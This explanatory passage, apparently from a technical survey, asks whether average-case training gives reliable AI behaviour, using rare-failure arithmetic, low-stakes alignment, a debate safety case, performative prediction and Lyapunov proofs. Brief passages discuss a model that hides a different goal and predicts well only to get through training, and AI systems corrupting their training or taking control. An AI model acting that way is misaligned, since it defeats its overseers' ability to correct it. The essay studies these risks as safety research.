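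Later tests confirm the loss in predictive accuracy. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity rose by more than 4 for a Llama chat model and by nearly 3 for a version of OLMo. The OLMo version was trained with DPO, which usually uses fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so the loss can occur even when a model doesn't generate its own answers during training. However, the tuned models were better at predicting conversational phrases.

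Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how well models compress ordinary text, which depends directly on log loss. For the 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS, the compression score fell from 0.176 to 0.160 after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. By their formula, the average loss rose from 2.6 to about 3.2 bits per token. They attribute the drop to advanced reinforcement learning, but post-training also includes supervised tuning, and they did not test the two separately.

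Post-training also tends to make models worse at predicting how people respond. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 26 million responses from psychological experiments. Post-trained models predicted these responses less well than their base models did in almost every comparison, and the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. But Centaur, a model tuned on human responses, improved by 0.28 on experiments it had not seen. Further training therefore doesn't have to make prediction worse, and its effect depends largely on what it rewards.

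Reinforcement learning can even improve prediction when prediction is its goal, as *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) found by training models to reason about the next token before predicting it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) points to supervised tuning as a source of some of the damage. On six general benchmarks, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model preserved its abilities, while supervised tuning reduced them. Reinforcement learning after supervised tuning also narrowed the model's range, raising the success rate on single attempts but lowering the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. Without supervised tuning, reinforcement learning raised both.

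For work that needs both good actions and good predictions, Li and colleagues suggest keeping two models, one that acts and one that predicts, and deciding case by case which to use.

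## Whether average-case training can give reliable behavior

Training a policy on its own runs lowers its average error in the states it reaches. But that average can be low even if the policy always fails in some rare state. How serious this is depends on how much damage one failure does and whether anyone can repair the damage.

### Four guarantees

"Reliable" may mean any of four things when applied to a policy. T is the number of steps in a run, and ε and δ are small numbers.

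| Guarantee | Statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low average loss on the expert's states | E[ℓ(s, π)] ≤ ε, with s drawn from d(expert) | What the policy does after leaving those states |
| Low average loss on the learner's own states | E[ℓ(s, π)] ≤ ε, with s drawn from d(π) | Where the errors fall and what each one costs |
| High probability that a whole run succeeds | P(success) ≥ 1 − δ | Which runs fail |
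| A bound for every state in a set | From every state in the set, the run stays within stated limits | What happens outside the set |

DAgger aims at the second guarantee. If the expert's own runs succeed, the log-loss bound for a policy class that contains a deterministic expert gives the third. METR's time horizons estimate the task length at which AI agents succeed 50 or 80 percent of the time.

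The second guarantee implies the third, but with a bound that is T times larger. If ℓ counts wrong actions, a run of T steps contains Tε of them on average, so the probability that it contains at least one is at most Tε. The third guarantee doesn't imply the fourth, because a policy with a success rate below 100 percent may still fail every time from some states. The fourth doesn't imply the first either, since a policy can keep a van on the road while steering differently from the expert at every moment.

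### A state met once in a million steps

Suppose a policy is perfect except in one state, where it takes a fatal action, and it reaches that state once in a million steps on average. If the loss per step is at most 1, this state adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss. A test of 10,000 steps has a 1 percent chance of reaching the state, and a test needs about three million steps to have a 95 percent chance of reaching it.

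About 0.1 percent of 1,000-step runs reach the fatal state, and the rest succeed. An operator can therefore expect about 1,000 fatal failures in a million runs. The policy satisfies the second guarantee with ε = 0.000001 and the third with δ = 0.001, but not the fourth for any set that includes the fatal state. Another policy might make a small steering error every hundred steps and always correct it. Its average error could be thousands of times higher, yet it might never crash.

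The same arithmetic applies to a language model that answers many separate queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the probability that at least one of n answers shows an unwanted behavior as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

where pᵢ is the probability that query i produces it. If one query in a million has p = 0.5 and the others have p = 0, the average is 0.0000005, but the chance of at least one failure in the million answers is one half.

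The largest values of p, the probability that a query produces a harmful answer, often account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore measure them on a small set of queries and extrapolate to larger sets. They assume that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer 0.1 percent of the time and the worst in 1,000 does so 1 percent of the time. They would then forecast 4.6 percent for the worst in 10,000 and 13 percent for the worst in 100,000.

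Tests of this forecasting method used requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to release a model, but across all the tests, about a third were too low. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption that fails if attackers discover a new kind of query.

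### When the average is enough

Some uses need only good average performance. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. In such a situation, all that matters is average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When the inputs change, the system may perform badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large.

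To make this precise, let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost if the system acts ideally from then on. It plays the same role as u, the cost of one wrong action before the expert takes over. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before new data can affect the system's behavior. The goal is a total loss over T decisions, compared with an ideal system, of at most order

ρk√T

Suppose ρ is $1, k is 100 and the constant in front is 1. Over a million decisions, the total loss is at most $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it is at most $1 million, or 1 cent per decision. If a single decision could cost $1 billion, the bound over the first million decisions would be $100 trillion, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. An irreversible failure makes ρ large because it destroys the value of everything that would have followed.

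Like DAgger's guarantee, the bound relies on a convexity condition from online learning, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect a similar result for neural networks. He also assumes that the training objective reflects each decision's long-term value, which people may not know until years later. Finally, AI systems must not be able to corrupt their training or take control before retraining can change them.

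A situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of small changes, none of which people can understand. He separates the problem of finding a good training objective from that of preventing sudden catastrophes, and considers the second harder to formulate.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacenter with no outside connection, and its operators then reset the datacenter. Its training uses debates between two AI systems before a simulated human judge. Continued training during use is supposed to keep the share of wrong actions below ε.

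Buhl and colleagues treat the remaining errors as if a skilled adversary had chosen them, and ask whether that many bad actions could cause an unacceptable result. For example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1 percent makes about 10 errors, so the setting is safe only if serious harm would take considerably more than 10 well-chosen bad actions. They acknowledge that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. Where a few errors can do great harm, continued training is not enough, and they would need evidence that the agent also behaves well when it isn't being trained.

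### What training on prediction leaves open

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people know only that a model learned to predict, it could behave in any way on inputs unlike its training data. This is logically correct, because training compares models only on the training data. Two models that make the same predictions there receive the same loss, whatever they do on other inputs. One might be predicting what its data source would show next, while the other might have a different goal and predict well only because that helps it get through training.

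But Hubinger and colleagues also argue that, among the models that fit the training data, training tends to favor simple ones. They consider prediction a simple goal for a model that already contains a lot of information about the world. "Satisfy human preferences" is much more complicated, so replacing it with some other goal could simplify the model more. They therefore expect it to be easier to train a model that really predicts than one that really satisfies human preferences.

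They discuss a gap in their argument. A predictive model also needs a rule for how its data were collected and must extend it to new situations. This could make honest prediction more complicated than a deceptive alternative. They also think reinforcement learning could turn a model's ability to predict people's plans into planning of its own.

The simplest solution isn't always the right one either, as the shortcuts in the star-graph task and the brake-light example showed. Good performance on new inputs is evidence that a model has generalized well on average, but it isn't enough to determine what the model does in a particular unfamiliar state.

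Self-correction is another possible solution, since a model that notices its mistakes and recovers needn't be right everywhere. In the earlier example, a model strays in 1 percent of steps but recovers often enough to be on track 91 percent of the time. If one departure in 1,000 is irreversible, the chance of an irreversible error is about 0.0009 percent per step, and about 60 percent of runs of 100,000 steps contain one. Self-correction reduces the harm only from errors that leave time for a correction. The ability to notice mistakes is also learned, so it too may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

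### A model that predicts itself perfectly

A learner can also predict its own output perfectly and still behave badly. Suppose a language model answers every prompt with the same sentence, giving each word a probability of 1. Its log loss on its own output is zero, the lowest possible value, but its answers are useless. Similarly, the learner that steers with u = −0.15x predicts all its own actions exactly but drives off the road.

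The second guarantee avoids this because its loss compares the learner's actions with the expert's answers in the same states. Without those answers, or some other measure of success, a model's accuracy on its own output measures only how predictable it is. Li and colleagues found that tuned chat models assign high probabilities to their own words, so this finding is not evidence of better control.

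### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can also come true because people act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers an applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people use that model. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two properties:

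- A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on data from D(θ). Retraining on the outcomes it produces would return the same model.
- A model θ is performatively optimal if its loss on D(θ) is at most the loss of any other model θ′ on D(θ′).

This kind of stability concerns repeated retraining, not the fading of disturbances as in control.

In one of their examples, a forecast affects how often a coin lands heads. In a simplified version, the forecast is 0.5 + θ, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε now measures the forecast's influence. Under squared error, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, this gives

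| | Forecast of heads | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal model | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The stable forecast is exactly right. The optimal forecast is 7.5 percentage points too high but has a lower loss, because it makes heads more common and the coin easier to predict. A bank could similarly improve its predictions by charging risky borrowers so much that nearly all of them default. So neither stability nor optimality shows that the outcome is good for anyone.

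Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. They also bound the distance between stable and optimal models. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the bound can be too loose to help, and that a stable model can have the *highest* possible loss. In a version of the paper's example, θ lies between −10 and 10, the outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The loss of a model on its own outcomes is then −0.25θ², which is lowest, at −25, when θ is 10 or −10. Each round of retraining sets θ equal to the last outcome, so θ goes from 10 to 7.5, then 5.6, and on toward 0, where the loss is 0. Each new model has a lower loss than the previous one on the data it was trained on, but a higher loss on the outcomes it then produces.

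Sometimes no stable model exists, as in an example from *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), where the best model has the value 1/2. Traffic forecasts could behave this way. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when an app puts the chance of a jam above 50 percent, and all use it otherwise. A forecast above 50 percent then leaves the road empty, and any other forecast jams it, so the forecast jumps between 0 and 100 percent each time the app is retrained.

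*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that researchers often look for stable models because they are easier to find and check than optimal ones. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) points out that optimality is harder to check because data collected under one model generally don't show how another would perform once people used it.

Continued retraining has limits even when the stakes are low. Christiano's argument assumes an objective that counts the later consequences of each decision. Retraining for predictive accuracy alone may instead settle on a model that correctly predicts its own effects but still does harm.

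### A proof for every state in a region

Control engineers can sometimes give the fourth guarantee with a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else in a region, and smaller after every step of the closed loop. If V keeps falling, the system can't move from a state with a low V to one with a high V. In the van example, V(x) = x² works for the learner with u = −0.35x, because each step reduces V by about 28 percent. It doesn't work for the equally accurate learner with u = −0.15x, because V grows by about 10 percent a step.

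The proof covers both rare and common states, but only inside its region. For example, a network might steer with u = −0.25 tanh(x), where tanh is nearly straight around zero and levels off farther out. This almost matches the expert's rule near the center line, but the steering becomes too weak farther away. V falls as long as the van is within about 0.89 of the center, so a van that starts at 0.8 returns and one that starts at 1 doesn't.

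The proof also requires a correct model of the van. If the multiplier without steering is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the same steering fails even near the center. A language model's next state can include a user's reply or the contents of a website, and no comparable equation describes those.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, used Lyapunov functions for neural networks that steer a small vehicle around an indoor track. The expert was a program that plans ten steps ahead, carries out the first steering action and then plans again. Some networks copied its actions. Others trained on a loss that measures how much a steering action raises the cost of the expert's best plan from there on. A third version combined both losses with a penalty for approaching the limit of what the researchers could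 certify. They tested each version with and without DAgger:

| Training | Distance from the path (root mean square) | Reported stability margin |
|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 5.65 cm | 0.0214 |
| Copying actions, with DAgger | 4.66 cm | 0.0249 |
| Cost of the plan | 5.58 cm | 0.0278 |
| Cost of the plan, with DAgger | 3.94 cm | 0.0307 |
| Both, with stability penalty | 4.30 cm | 0.0316 |
| Both, with stability penalty and DAgger | 3.88 cm | 0.0362 |

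A network is certified if its margin is positive. All six networks passed, including the plain copy, so certification doesn't identify which one follows the path best. Steering error didn't identify it either, since the network closest to the expert, with an average error of 1.82 degrees, strayed farther from the path than one with an error of 2.61 degrees. The paper gives no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

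Vu and colleagues do not explicitly specify the region in which the certificate holds. The certificate relies on a linear model of the vehicle, with known mass and tire properties, small sideways slip and separate compensation for curves. The tests ran at only 0.15 meters per second. The networks on the vehicle received eight inputs, including speed and the previous steering angle, while the certified equations use only four measures of position and heading error.

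The proof has a more basic problem. It treats each hidden unit of the network as an amplifier whose gain can be anything from 0 to 1, and it requires V to fall for all of these gains. If every gain is 0, the network makes no correction, so in the paper's model a vehicle that is parallel to a straight path but off to one side stays there, and V doesn't fall. The reported margins therefore can't follow from the equations as printed. They may depend on a narrower range of gains that the paper doesn't mention.

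Assuming a range of gains would be a reasonable fix. The hidden units use tanh, and the gain of a tanh unit stays above 0.76 when its input is between −1 and 1. A proof could assume gains in that range and then show that the vehicle never leaves the states where the assumption holds. Those states would form the missing region.
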